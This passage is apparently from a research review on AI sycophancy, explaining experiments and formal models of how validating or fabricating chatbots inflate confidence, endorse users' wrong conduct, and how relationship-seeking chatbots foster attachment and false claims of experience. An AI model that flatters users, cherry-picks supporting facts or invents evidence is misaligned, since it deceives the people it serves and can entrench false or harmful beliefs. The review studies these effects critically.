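| To break the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| At random within the rule | 29.5% | −56.8 points |

The confirming and random chatbots both showed only triples that obeyed the rule, so they differed in validation while falsehood stayed at zero. Comparing their results is close to estimating P(0, 1, 0) − P(0, 0, 0), except that the outcome is a confidence rating and not a harmful belief.

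Confidence differed by 30 points between people shown triples that confirmed their guess and people shown triples that broke it, a large effect (Cohen's d = 1.04), but the difference in their discovery rates could have been due to chance. Random triples helped the most, perhaps because a triple like 40-6-18 rules out several wrong guesses at once, whereas 2-8-14 still rises in equal steps and so suggests another wrong rule.

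In the random group, 16.1% of people dropped out without giving a final rating, compared with 1.8% of those whose chatbot confirmed their guesses. Dropout can't explain the whole result, because even if everyone who left had kept their original confidence, the random group's average confidence would still have fallen by about 48 points.

The result for unmodified GPT-5.1 is harder to interpret, because its effects were statistically equivalent to those of the confirming chatbot even though nobody had told it to agree. Batista and Griffiths suggest several possible reasons, including that the model treats a stated guess as a request for an example. In that case it would be complying with a request more than flattering the participant, but the participant would be misled in the same way.

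The experiment also tested praise, using a fifth chatbot that was told to validate participants' thinking enthusiastically and make them feel intelligent, but was told nothing about the triples. In this group 11.8% found the rule, so adding praise to the standard model did not lower the discovery rate. With only about 100 people per group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect in either direction.

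### One-sided facts and approving words

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested opinions that people already held, whereas participants in the number task had invented their hypotheses a minute earlier. In three experiments, 3,285 people had short conversations with chatbots, most of which were about a divisive political issue.

The first experiment described in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) divided 1,083 Americans into four groups. Three groups discussed gun control with GPT-4o, which had instructions to affirm participants' views in one group, instructions to question them in another, and no instructions in the third. The fourth, a control group, talked with a chatbot about owning dogs and cats. Participants rated their agreement with gun control, and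 their certainty, before and after the conversation.

*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the affirming chatbot raised attitude extremity, roughly how far a view is from the middle of the scale, by 2.68 percentage points and certainty by 4.04. The questioning chatbot lowered extremity by 2.28 points. GPT-4o without instructions did not make attitudes significantly more extreme. A second experiment, with 1,019 people, used GPT-5 and extended the design to abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

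In the third experiment, 1,183 people talked to GPT-5, Claude or Gemini. The researchers tried to separate the parts of sycophancy by testing affirming and disagreeing chatbots, each in a version that supplied facts and a version that didn't. The affirming chatbot left people with more extreme attitudes than the disagreeing one when both supplied facts, but Iyer reports no difference when neither did. Rathje and colleagues conclude that one-sided facts increase extremity and certainty, while validation makes the conversation more enjoyable.

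Whether validation affected belief in this experiment depends on what the word covers. The affirming chatbot chose its facts to suit the user's opinion, so supplying them was itself a way of endorsing the belief. The experiment separates endorsement backed by evidence from endorsement in approving words alone, and the approving words had little effect on belief. That fits the number task, where the choice of examples had a large effect on confidence.

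The split is less exact than the summary suggests. It compares affirming chatbots with disagreeing ones, and in the first experiment nearly half of the gap between them came from the disagreeing chatbot making people more moderate. The same could be true of the gap in the third experiment. Finding no difference when the chatbots gave no facts also doesn't prove that approval has no effect, especially when the effects are only 2 or 3 points. A "fact" here is anything the chatbot presented as one. Costello and colleagues found false claims even in arguments that GPT-4o was supposed to keep accurate, so hallucination may account for some of the effect.

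After talking to an affirming chatbot, participants were also more likely to rate themselves above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. For someone developing a grandiose belief, this might matter more than a small shift in their views on gun control, but the experiments did not follow anyone long enough to find out.

### Judging one's own conduct

A chatbot's approval adds little to years of public argument about gun control. It may matter more when someone wants to know whether they behaved badly in a quarrel, because much of the available evidence is other people's judgement. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of question in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*.

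They first compared 11 models with human advisers. On 3,027 requests for personal advice, the human replies endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48% higher, apparently in percentage points. The researchers also took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time on average. On 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the act 47% of the time.

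These rates count only replies that clearly endorsed or rejected the action. For the advice questions, the median model gave just 885 such replies. The human rate on the Reddit posts is zero because of how the researchers selected the posts. A high endorsement rate could also reflect general leniency rather than favoritism toward the user. To show favoritism, researchers would have to give the model the other person's account of the same quarrel.

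The effects were larger than in the political experiments. In one study, 804 participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the forum and read a reply that either defended or criticised their conduct. Those who read the defence rated themselves about 2 points more in the right on a seven-point scale than those who read the criticism, and were 1.45 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

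The preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) also controlled for tone. GPT-4o rewrote each reply to keep the same content but sound like a close friend, using phrases such as "I'm here for you". The friendly versions had no significant effect on either judgement, and they didn't strengthen or weaken the effect of endorsement. A few affectionate words in a single reply convey little intimacy, so this is better evidence about tone than about relationships.

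In another study, 801 people read the neutral versions, and the researchers told half of them that a person had written the reply. Endorsement had about the same effect on both groups, though participants trusted the reply more when they thought it came from a person.

In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight turns. The model had instructions to treat the participant's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. Participants with the approving version rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right than those with the disapproving version, and their willingness to make amends was 0.49 points lower. The Star's *Seeking a sounding board?* (2026) describes a man who had argued with his partner about contact with his ex-girlfriend. He first admitted that he might be downplaying his partner's feelings,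 but within a few messages he decided that his partner was in the wrong.

Cheng and colleagues mainly varied whether the chatbot endorsed the belief "I was right". Factual error probably played a small part, since the chatbots were mostly judging conduct that the participants or a written scenario had described. But the approving replies also mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, so the replies differed in the considerations they raised as well as in their verdict, much like the one-sided facts in the political experiments.

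As Batista and Griffiths' account requires, many participants also described the approving chatbot as "objective" or "fair", and in the study that varied the supposed author, endorsement had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser more objective. Rathje and colleagues likewise found that people considered affirming chatbots unbiased and disagreeing ones highly biased.

The main weakness of these experiments is that they had no comparison group that received neutral advice or none. Cheng and colleagues explain that they left out neutral replies because readers often took them as approval. In the live study, they checked that the approving chatbot endorsed users about as often as commercial models do, but they instructed the other chatbot to condemn them. The experiments therefore compared approval with condemnation, and it is unclear how much of each effect came from approval.

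### When the chatbot also gives the other side

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found something different in an experiment with a no-chat control group. Its 1,500 participants each faced ten decisions from a set of 30, including investing money, forecasting the stock market and sharing cash with a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning, for example towards sending the stranger "little or nothing". They then talked to an ordinary chatbot, talked to one instructed to be more sycophantic, or went straight to their decision.

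The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic by all of the study's measures. It gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and its language was flattering. Yet people who used it moved away from their initial leaning. Compared with the group that had no chat, the gap between people with opposite initial leanings shrank by 0.22 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers for predictions, and 82.3% expected the gap to grow.

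The more sycophantic chatbot moved people away from their leaning less than the ordinary one did, but it did not push them significantly further towards it than having no chat. Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that the information in the advice outweighed its slant. A user who hears 16 arguments in favour and 10 against may not have heard those 10 before. In tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot also made people slightly more accurate.

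How much validation distorts belief may depend less on how often the chatbot agrees than on whether the user sees any contrary evidence, which would help to reconcile the experiments. In the number task, the confirming chatbot never showed participants a triple that contradicted their guess, and their confidence rose. The advice chatbot favoured the user's leaning but didn't hide the alternatives, and people learned from them. The unbroken reassurance that Allan Brooks alleges is closer to the number task.

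The decisions also differed from his in that participants had just formed their leanings, and few people have much personal stake in a hypothetical portfolio. The sycophantic version increased supportive arguments, agreement and flattery together, so we can't tell from the experiment which of them mattered. Conlon and Schwardmann cite an experiment on self-driving cars in which agreement without flattery raised trust in the chatbot but left attitudes mostly unchanged.

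The experiments also produced conflicting results about what users want. Participants in Cheng's and Rathje's studies preferred the affirming chatbot, while Conlon and Schwardmann's found the more sycophantic one less useful and less enjoyable. This may be because Cheng's and Rathje's participants were comparing approval with criticism, while Conlon and Schwardmann's were comparing a lot of approval with even more.

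### How far this is from delusion

None of these people became deluded. Some shifted their views on gun control by less than 3 points, and others felt somewhat more justified about an old argument. The number task took a median of 5.4 minutes and had nothing to do with participants' lives. Delusions can lead someone to lose a job or a marriage, and a small shift in a healthy volunteer may not be an early stage of a delusion.

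Batista and Griffiths accept that their task was abstract and that it didn't make anyone lose touch with reality. They argue that the same mechanism can still make people very confident on very little evidence, and that this fits existing cognitive models of delusion. They are unsure whether the effect would be weaker for deeply held beliefs, which are harder to shift, or stronger, because developers train models to avoid giving offence on such subjects.

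Cheng and colleagues reply that they asked about fairly mild conflicts to avoid distressing people. They add that commercial models also endorse much more harmful behaviour, so the effects outside the laboratory could be far more severe. They found similar effects across participants with different personalities and backgrounds, and conclude that almost anyone can be susceptible.

These replies explain why the experiments might understate the danger, but they don't show that small shifts add up. In Batista and Griffiths' model, confidence keeps rising as supporting examples accumulate, but real users also hear from friends, employers and other sources. And someone whose belief can be shifted by one point on a seven-point scale isn't necessarily susceptible to delusion.

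The number task gives some reason to doubt the comparison. Delusions resist contrary evidence, but participants' confidence fell by more than half the scale after they saw a few random triples. These participants hadn't received weeks of validation first, and no reported experiment has validated people's beliefs for weeks and then corrected them. Such an experiment would test more directly whether validation makes beliefs resistant to correction as well as confidently held.

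*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports five preregistered studies with 3,075 people, including the longest experiment so far, which followed a representative American sample for three weeks. The outcomes were mostly social. The sycophantic chatbots, which both acknowledged people's feelings and endorsed their views, reliably made people feel understood and validated, which participants associated more with close relationships. They also changed how people approached those relationships. Over the three weeks, people felt good during their conversations but showed no gain in intellectual humility, the readiness to accept that one might be wrong. This result does not show that their humility declined or that anyone's false beliefs grew stronger.

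## A formal model that separates error from validation

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra et al., 2026) simulates thousands of long conversations, changing one chatbot behaviour at a time. The simulated user starts with no opinion, is unaffected by flattery and revises her beliefs exactly by Bayes' rule. If even this user becomes convinced of something false, careless thinking can't be the only explanation for delusional spirals.

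### One round of conversation

The simulation reduces the subject to one question with a true answer and a false one. As an invented example, suppose the question is whether a supplement helps people sleep, and it doesn't. The user starts 50% sure that it does. Each round of conversation has four steps.

1. The user states an opinion, which she draws at random in proportion to her belief. If she is 70% sure that the supplement works, she says so in 70% of rounds.
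2. The chatbot privately draws two data points, such as two people's reports of how they slept. Each favours the true answer with probability 3/5 and the false answer with probability 2/5.
3. The chatbot tells her about one data point.
4. The user updates her belief.

The *sycophancy rate*, π, is the share of rounds in which the chatbot picks whichever reply most supports the opinion the user has just stated. In the remaining rounds, it picks one of its two data points at random and reports it accurately. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each setting. They counted a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user's confidence in the false answer reached 99%.

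In the basic version, the user is naive and assumes that the chatbot always reports its data at random. Each report in favour of the false answer therefore multiplies her odds on it by (3/5)/(2/5) = 1.5, and each report against it divides them by 1.5. Starting from even odds, she passes 99% confidence in the false answer once she has heard 12 more reports for it than against it, because her odds are then 1.5¹², or about 130 to 1. Her belief depends only on this difference, which rises or falls by one each round, and a spiral occurs when it reaches 12.

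### Four chatbots

The *impartial* chatbot has a sycophancy rate of zero. The *randomly hallucinating* chatbot invents data in a share π of rounds, regardless of the user's opinion. In the same share of rounds, the *fabricating sycophant* tells the user whatever supports her opinion, whether or not it has such data. The *factual sycophant* can only choose between its two real data points, so if both contradict her opinion, she still receives evidence against it.

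The table shows what happens to a naive user when the last three chatbots behave this way in every round (π = 1). The figures follow by arithmetic from the likelihoods of 3/5 and 2/5 and are not results from the paper. A positive step is a move towards the false answer.

| Chatbot | Average step when she states the false view | Average step when she states the true view | Tipping point | Chance of reaching 99% within 100 rounds |
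|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial | −0.2 | −0.2 | None | About 0.7% |
| Randomly hallucinating | 0 | 0 | None | About 23% |
| Factual sycophant | +0.28 | −0.68 | 71% belief | About 15% |
| Fabricating sycophant | +1 | −1 | 50% belief | About 50% |

The factual sycophant's +0.28 arises because it can choose between only two data points. When the user states the false view, both data points contradict her with probability 3/5 × 3/5 = 0.36. In the other 64% of rounds, at least one supports her, and the chatbot reports a supporting one. The average step is therefore 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28. When she states the true view, the chatbot has a supporting data point 84% of the time, so the average step is 0.16 − 0.84 = −0.68.

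The tipping point is the level of belief *p* at which these pushes cancel out:

0.28*p* − 0.68(1 − *p*) = 0, so *p* ≈ 0.71.

The factual sycophant moves the user towards the truth on average if her confidence in the false answer is below 71%, and towards the falsehood if it is above that. It will therefore usually correct an undecided user and entrench a convinced one. For the fabricating sycophant the tipping point is 50%, which is where she starts, so a few early replies can decide which way she goes. The facts have no influence on the outcome, and about half of these users end up certain of the false answer.

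The last column gives the four probabilities without intimacy in the notation for separate contributions, from P(0, 0, 0) for the impartial chatbot to P(1, 1, 0) for the fabricating sycophant. Error alone adds about 22 percentage points and validation alone adds about 14, but together they add about 49. The causes interact because an invented data point does more damage when it always favours the user's current opinion.

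Error looks more harmful than validation here partly because π = 1 is an extreme setting, in which the chatbot invents all its data at random. If an otherwise impartial chatbot invented 5% of its replies at random, close to GPT-4o's error rate in Costello and colleagues' accuracy test, a naive user's chance of ever reaching 99% would rise only from about 0.8% to 1.0%.

### What the simulations found

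The chatbots ranked in the same order in the simulated conversations. Catastrophic spirals were more common with random errors than with impartial reports, and most common with sycophantic fabrications. Restricting the sycophant to real data lowered the rate below that of both hallucinating chatbots. But the rate still rose with π, and even at π = 0.1 it was significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot. Since the factual sycophant never says anything false, that increase comes from validation, separately from error. Chandra and colleagues conclude that reducing hallucinations will not solve the problem unless developers also address sycophancy.

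At π = 0.1, the increase is significant but small. By the same arithmetic, a naive user of the factual sycophant has a 1.3% chance of ever reaching 99%, compared with 0.8% for the impartial chatbot. At this rate the sycophant's replies push even a fully convinced user back towards the truth on average, so she spirals only through an unlucky run of data. Replies push a convinced user towards the falsehood on average once π passes about 17% for the fabricating sycophant and about 42% for the factual one.

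How much truthfulness helps also depends on how many facts the chatbot can choose from. With two, it often has none that support the false view. With five, that would happen in only 8% of rounds, and the tipping point would fall from 71% to 54%, close to the fabricating sycophant's. On most real subjects, a language model has far more than five facts to draw on, so the simulation may overstate how much protection accuracy gives.

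The results also hold for a milder chatbot that doesn't always find the most flattering reply. The chatbot in Batista and Griffiths' mathematical account, for example, draws examples as if the user's guess were true. With the likelihoods used here, it would support her stated opinion in 60% of rounds. Her tipping point would still be 50%, but she would move towards certainty more slowly. Batista and Griffiths show that long conversations help her only when the source is unbiased, because her beliefs then converge on whichever hypothesis best predicts the data.

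### How often real chatbots validate

Chandra and colleagues treat sycophancy rates of 50% to 70% as realistic. Benchmarks have found rates in this range, but they measure something different from π. Batista and Griffiths cite a test by Fanous and colleagues that found sycophantic behaviour in 58.2% of cases on medical and mathematical questions. In only 14.7% of cases, the models changed a correct answer to an incorrect one after the user disagreed. Batista and Griffiths also cite a test by Wang and colleagues, in which a simple statement of opinion led seven families of models to agree with incorrect beliefs 63.7% of the time on average, with a range from 46.6% to 95.1%.

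At π = 0.58, both sycophants have a tipping point, at 57% belief for the one that fabricates and 86% for the factual one, but at π = 0.147 neither does. The tendency to give in on a medical question also differs from the tendency to choose the most agreeable fact in every message, so neither figure can be entered directly into the model.

### Warning the user

Chandra and colleagues also simulated an *informed* user, who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic but not how sycophantic it is. She starts by treating every value of π between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After each reply, she revises her beliefs about both the question and the chatbot. If the chatbot seems to agree with whatever she says, she gives its reports less weight.

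Informed users learned roughly how sycophantic their chatbot was, and they spiralled much less often than naive users at every value of π. With a very sycophantic chatbot, most stayed near 50% confidence because they realised they had no reliable source of information. With a less sycophantic one, they tended to become confident in the truth. Some informed users still spiralled, however. With the fabricating sycophant, their rate of spiralling was significantly above the impartial baseline for π from 0.1 to 0.5. It fell from 0.6 upwards, because such frequent agreement made the sycophancy easy to recognise.

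Two of the rankings from the naive case reversed. When π was 0.8 or higher, random errors caused more spirals than sycophantic fabrications. The user can notice that a sycophantic chatbot's replies follow her own statements. Random errors have no such pattern, and she has few true reports to check them against.

The factual sycophant also became more dangerous than the fabricating one, with spiral rates significantly above the baseline from π = 0.2 upwards. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selected facts are harder to detect statistically than fabrications. Simple arithmetic supports this. When a user is 50% sure, an impartial chatbot will agree with her stated opinion half the time, and will agree ten times in a row only about once in 1,000 tries. The fabricating sycophant at π = 1 will agree every time, which soon exposes it. The factual sycophant will agree 74% of the time, and seven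 or eight agreements in ten could easily happen by chance.

Accuracy and warnings can therefore work against each other to some extent, because removing the falsehoods removes the evidence that would have made a wary user suspicious. Still, an informed user of the factual sycophant did better than a naive user of the same chatbot at every value of π.

Bayesian updating limits the risk of a catastrophic spiral, although the phrase "even in ideal Bayesians" may suggest that good reasoning offers no protection. If an informed user's picture of the sycophantic chatbot is correct, her odds on the false answer start at 1 and, averaged over all possible conversations, stay at 1. They can therefore reach 99 in at most one conversation in 99. Her chance of a catastrophic spiral is thus at most about 1%, averaged over the values of π she considered equally likely. It can be higher at particular values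 only if it is lower at others.

The naive user can exceed this limit because she updates flawlessly on a false assumption about where her evidence comes from. Her failure is less surprising than it might sound for an ideal reasoner, though many real users may make the same assumption. Chandra and colleagues reply that small risks matter at scale, quoting Sam Altman's remark that 0.1% of a billion users is still a million people. But their simulated rates are not estimates of how often real users spiral, so they can't be multiplied by the number of ChatGPT users.

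The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove* reports that the paper cites nearly 300 documented cases of "AI psychosis" and at least 14 deaths. These cases motivated the model, but its numbers don't come from them. The word "prove" in the headline is too strong for the main results, which come from simulations. The simulations show that validation could cause spirals under the stated assumptions, so the argument depends on how realistic those assumptions are.

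### Do people treat selected facts as a fair sample?

People behaved much like the naive user in the number-guessing experiment, but not in Conlon and Schwardmann's decision experiment, even though the ordinary chatbot in that experiment was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it favoured the user's initial leaning. Conlon and Schwardmann cite the model among the reasons for worrying about sycophancy.

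A naive user who is 60% sure of something might hear 16 arguments for her view and 10 against. If each argument counted as much as a data point in the simulation, the six extra arguments for her view would make her about 94% sure. People in the experiment moved away from their leanings instead.

They may have discounted the support of a chatbot they knew to be agreeable, or the opposing arguments may have been newer to them. The simulation cannot represent the second possibility, because every data point is new to the user and has the same weight. It also delivers only one data point per reply, so a sycophantic reply never includes the other side, whereas real chatbot replies often mention objections.

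Another simplification is that users in the model do not resist correction. A naive user who is 99% sure of the false answer would return to 50% after 12 net reports in favour of the true one. Her belief stays high because the same chatbot keeps supporting it. In that respect, it resembles Allan Brooks's belief more than a clinical delusion.

### Evidence from outside the conversation

The simulated user has no source of information other than the chatbot. Suppose that in every round she also sees one fair data point from elsewhere, which moves her 0.2 steps towards the truth on average. At π = 1, the fabricating sycophant's tipping point would rise from 50% to 60%, and the factual sycophant's from 71% to about 92%. For a user who is already convinced, two such data points per round would outweigh the factual sycophant, but it would take five to cancel out the fabricating one. Accuracy therefore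 helps more when users keep consulting other sources.

Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, built outside evidence into a different kind of model. They describe belief as a quantity *H* that changes continuously. *H* is the logarithm of the odds on the delusional view, so it is positive when the user favours that view and negative when she favours the objective one. In slightly simplified notation, it changes at the rate

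d*H*/d*t* = −Θ(*H*) + *aH* − *k*(μ + noise).

The first term, Θ(*H*), is the user's own tendency to return to a settled opinion. The second term is the feedback from validation. Its strength, *a*, is the product of how much the chatbot echoes her and how much she likes flattery, so it is zero if either is zero. In the last term, μ is how strongly the cited sources favour the truth, and *k* is how much weight she gives them.

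Left alone, a user with no bias either way switches between the two views at a rate *r*. Without evidence from the chatbot, she drifts back to indecision as long as *a* is less than 2*r*. When *a* exceeds 2*r*, indecision becomes unstable, and a small tilt in either direction grows until she settles firmly on one side. If she settles on the false belief, strong, genuine evidence can still change her mind, but it has to overcome the feedback.

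In this model, the factual sycophant is a chatbot whose sources change with the user's opinion. Ghosh and colleagues set μ = −*bH*, so the more strongly she believes, the more the evidence favours her belief. Substituting this into the equation turns the evidence term into *kbH*, which adds to the validation feedback and raises the total feedback strength from *a* to *a* + *kb*. An informed user, who gives flattery no weight, has *a* = 0, but *kb* remains, so a chatbot that selects its facts can still trap her if she trusts its sources enough. This agrees with Chandra and colleagues' finding that warnings work less well against a factual sycophant.

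The comparison with a hallucinating chatbot is less convincing. Ghosh and colleagues find that better sources can counter the hallucinating chatbot, while the cherry-picking chatbot is harder to deal with. But in the main comparison they fixed the hallucinating chatbot's μ at 1, so its evidence steadily favours the truth, and gave the cherry-picking chatbot evidence that always favours the user. Much of the difference therefore comes from these assumptions.

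Their proposed test for sycophancy is more practical. An undecided user can open several separate conversations, leaning slightly one way in some and slightly the other way in the rest. If the chatbot gives evidence for whichever side the user leans toward, it is probably sycophantic. The test would also catch a factual sycophant, which fact-checking each claim would not.

*Teacher Knows It Best* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) extends the model to a simulated network of 1,000 people, who each talk to a chatbot and tend to conform to their neighbours. Without intervention, the members remained stuck in the false belief, so contact with other people alone did not protect them when everyone had the same kind of chatbot. The network escaped when the researchers turned a small share of the best-connected members into "teachers", who ignored their neighbours and moved towards the truth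 at a constant speed. If the teachers themselves started out sufficiently misled, a few well-connected, fast-learning teachers worked better than many slow ones for the same budget.

The teachers succeed partly because they are by definition immune to pressure and nobody can stop listening to them. It would be harder to correct false beliefs in a network where believers cut their ties to doubters, as Brooks did when he withdrew from his family.

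### A chatbot without a memory

The simulated chatbots draw new data every round, respond only to the user's latest statement, and don't try to stay consistent with their earlier replies. If the user changes her mind, a fully sycophantic chatbot immediately agrees with her new view. This doesn't fit well with Brooks's account, in which ChatGPT kept reassuring him when he asked for reality checks.

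In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) fitted a model of mutual influence to chat logs from 19 people, most of whom felt that chatbots had harmed them. The model fitted the logs better when user and chatbot influenced each other than when only the user influenced the chatbot, which supports the general idea of a feedback loop. But the largest influence over time was from the chatbot's earlier messages to its own later ones. Chandra and colleagues' model doesn't include this influence. Adding it would make an early mistake more serious, because the chatbot would keep defending the false view after the user had started to doubt it.

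The sycophancy rate also stays fixed throughout each simulated conversation. Ghosh and colleagues describe an extension by Gallacher in which the chatbot becomes more sycophantic when the user is satisfied. In that version, spirals develop faster, and sycophancy can emerge from the feedback.

None of these models represents simulated intimacy. A data point has the same effect whether it comes from a neutral program or a devoted companion, so the simulations can't estimate what intimacy contributes. But intimacy may also prolong conversations, which would increase the risk. With a chatbot whose reports are pure noise, a naive user has about a 1.5% chance of reaching 99% confidence in the false answer within 25 rounds. If affection keeps her talking for 100 rounds, that chance rises to 23%.

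## What simulated intimacy does on its own

A chatbot's declaration of love carries no information about whether a cipher is broken or a supplement works, so the formal models could leave intimacy out. If intimacy helps someone believe a falsehood about the world, it must do so indirectly. It can also produce false beliefs about the chatbot itself, and it can hurt people who believe nothing false.

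### Four routes from intimacy to harm

With *longer exposure*, affection keeps the user talking for more hours, which gives the chatbot's ordinary errors and endorsements more time to add up.

*Greater trust* makes each message more persuasive, even if the user spends no more time with the chatbot. Someone who would look up a stranger's claim about a drug may accept it from a chatbot that feels like a friend.

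The *loss of other people* happens outside the conversation. A user who spends every evening with a companion chatbot sees less of the relatives or colleagues who would have objected to a harmful belief. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) suggests that socially anxious people may be especially likely to replace human company with a chatbot, because it can't reject them and has no needs of its own. They then have fewer chances to check their beliefs against other people's reactions, a process called reality testing.

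Simulated intimacy most directly causes false beliefs about the chatbot itself. The user concludes from the intimate language that the chatbot is conscious or loves them, and can make this mistake without believing any theory about ciphers or spies.

| Route | How it can lead to a false belief | Harm it can do without one |
|---|---|---|
| Longer exposure | Errors and validation have more time to accumulate | Lost sleep, neglected work, dependence |
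| Greater trust | The user checks fewer of the chatbot's claims | Disclosure of private information |
| Loss of other people | Nobody objects to the belief | Isolation |
| Beliefs about the chatbot | The belief is itself false | None, because the route consists of a false belief |

Grief over a chatbot can arise with or without a false belief. A user may miss a companion after the company changes or withdraws it, while knowing that it was software, much as people miss a fictional character. Another user may grieve because he thinks the company has killed a conscious being. Learning how chatbots work might console him, but it would do little for the user who already knew the companion was software.

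The routes also need different experiments. A five-minute chat can show whether intimacy raises trust. To test whether intimacy increases exposure, an experiment must let participants decide how long to talk. Losing touch with friends takes weeks or months, so a study of that effect must last at least as long.

### A month with a relationship-seeking chatbot

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on intimacy. The experiment used a *steering vector*, a set of numbers added to a model's internal activity as it processes text, to push the model's replies towards a chosen trait. Multiplying the vector by a larger number strengthens the push, and a negative number reverses it.

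The researchers trained the vector on pairs of contrasting replies and applied it to Llama-3.1-70B, an open model, to make five versions. The most relationship-seeking version joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had personal experiences and told the user more about itself as the conversations went on. The most relationship-avoiding version was cold and formal. Steering had an advantage over written instructions, because simulated users who asked a steered chatbot to change its manner had little success.

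In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned people to discuss either emotional topics or UK policy, and gave half of them a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations. In a separate trial, another 1,506 people had a single session and answered follow-up questions about a month later.

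The table compares people who had a relationship-seeking version with people who had a relationship-avoiding one, on scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 |
| Relying on the chatbot between sessions | +2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| Seeing the chatbot as a friend, not a tool | +14.5 |
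| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Impression that AI seems conscious | +11.0 |
| Belief that AI really is conscious or has feelings | +4.9 |
| Rating of the chatbot as helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |

Simulated intimacy increased attachment but did not measurably improve wellbeing. After a month, the two groups' emotional health differed by 0.00 standard deviations. Their social health, which covered loneliness and contact with other people, differed by 0.04, which could have been due to chance. The relationship-seeking chatbots improved people's mood during a conversation, but this benefit shrank over the weeks.

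People also tired of the intimacy. In the first session they found the relationship-seeking chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. Sadness at the end of the week grew over the same period, mostly in the last week, when everyone was about to lose access. The paid study was also ending, which could explain some of the sadness but not why it rose more steeply among people with relationship-seeking chatbots.

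Kirk and colleagues describe a pattern of "wanting" the chatbot more while "liking" it less, which they consider an early sign of dependence. They classified 23% of participants as showing it. They estimate that one additional person would develop the pattern for every 23 given a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one, or for every 11 if the conversations were also about emotional topics. The classification is based on questionnaire answers over one month and is not a diagnosis. People can develop the pattern without being mistaken about what the chatbot is.

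At the end of the trial, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. Overall, they were no more likely to say goodbye to a relationship-seeking chatbot than to a relationship-avoiding one, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt worse afterwards.

Attachment and the wish for future companionship were strongest when simulated intimacy was set to half its maximum, and people liked the most intimate version less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the median model released in 2025 shows a little over a quarter of the maximum intimacy, so ordinary chatbots may be closer to the level that produces the most attachment than an openly romantic one would be.

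### What the trial says about each route

The evidence that simulated intimacy changes beliefs on its own is clearest for beliefs about the chatbot. A month of relationship-seeking replies made people more inclined to think that AI in general is conscious, although most still thought it wasn't. A single session had no detectable effect on this belief. Repeated exposure may be necessary, or the effect of one session may have faded by the time people answered the question a month later.

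The trial provides much less evidence about longer exposure, because the researchers set the length of the conversations. Even ten minutes in each of 20 sessions comes to little more than three hours, about 1% of the time that Allan Brooks spent with ChatGPT. The stronger wish for future companionship suggests that people would have talked longer if they could, and romantic messages were associated with longer conversations in Moore and colleagues' chat logs. But people also found the chatbot less engaging over time, which suggests the opposite.

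Three hours in a month also leaves plenty of time for friends, so finding no effect on social health doesn't rule out that heavy users lose contact with other people. As for trust, participants relied slightly more on the relationship-seeking chatbots but found them no more helpful. The main results don't show whether intimacy made people accept more false claims.

The results also don't isolate the effect of intimacy, because validation changed with it. Sycophancy scores rose from 36.9% at the coldest setting tested to 88.6% at the warmest. The trial used a narrower range, so its chatbots probably differed less in sycophancy, but the intimate ones were very likely still more agreeable. The three-week study of sycophantic chatbots found that they made people feel understood, and that effect could account for part of the 10-point difference in this trial.

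The vector increased false statements about the chatbot along with simulated intimacy and validation, because any language model's claim to have lived through something is false. Most of the model's scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning and other skills hardly changed within the range the trial used, which makes it less likely that its errors about other subjects increased much.

The comparison with a cold chatbot also resembles Cheng and colleagues' comparison of approval with condemnation. Some of each difference may come from the coldness of one version rather than the intimacy of the other. Kirk and colleagues included an unsteered version between the two, but they were less confident that it behaved consistently, because users could more easily change its style.

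### Time chosen by the user

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Phang and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between MIT and OpenAI, reports another four-week trial, in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. Participants could decide how much to use it. Each person used text, a neutral voice or an "engaging" voice designed to be more expressive, and had personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations.

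These assigned conditions had no significant effect on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. But participants who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on these measures, whichever version they had.

Longer exposure and the loss of contact with other people could explain the result for heavy users, but people who are becoming lonelier for other reasons may also turn to a chatbot more often. Cause and effect are also unclear in the finding that people who came to see the chatbot as a friend ended the month more dependent on it and less sociable. The researchers measured whether people saw it as a friend at the end of the month, so dependence may have led them to see it that way.

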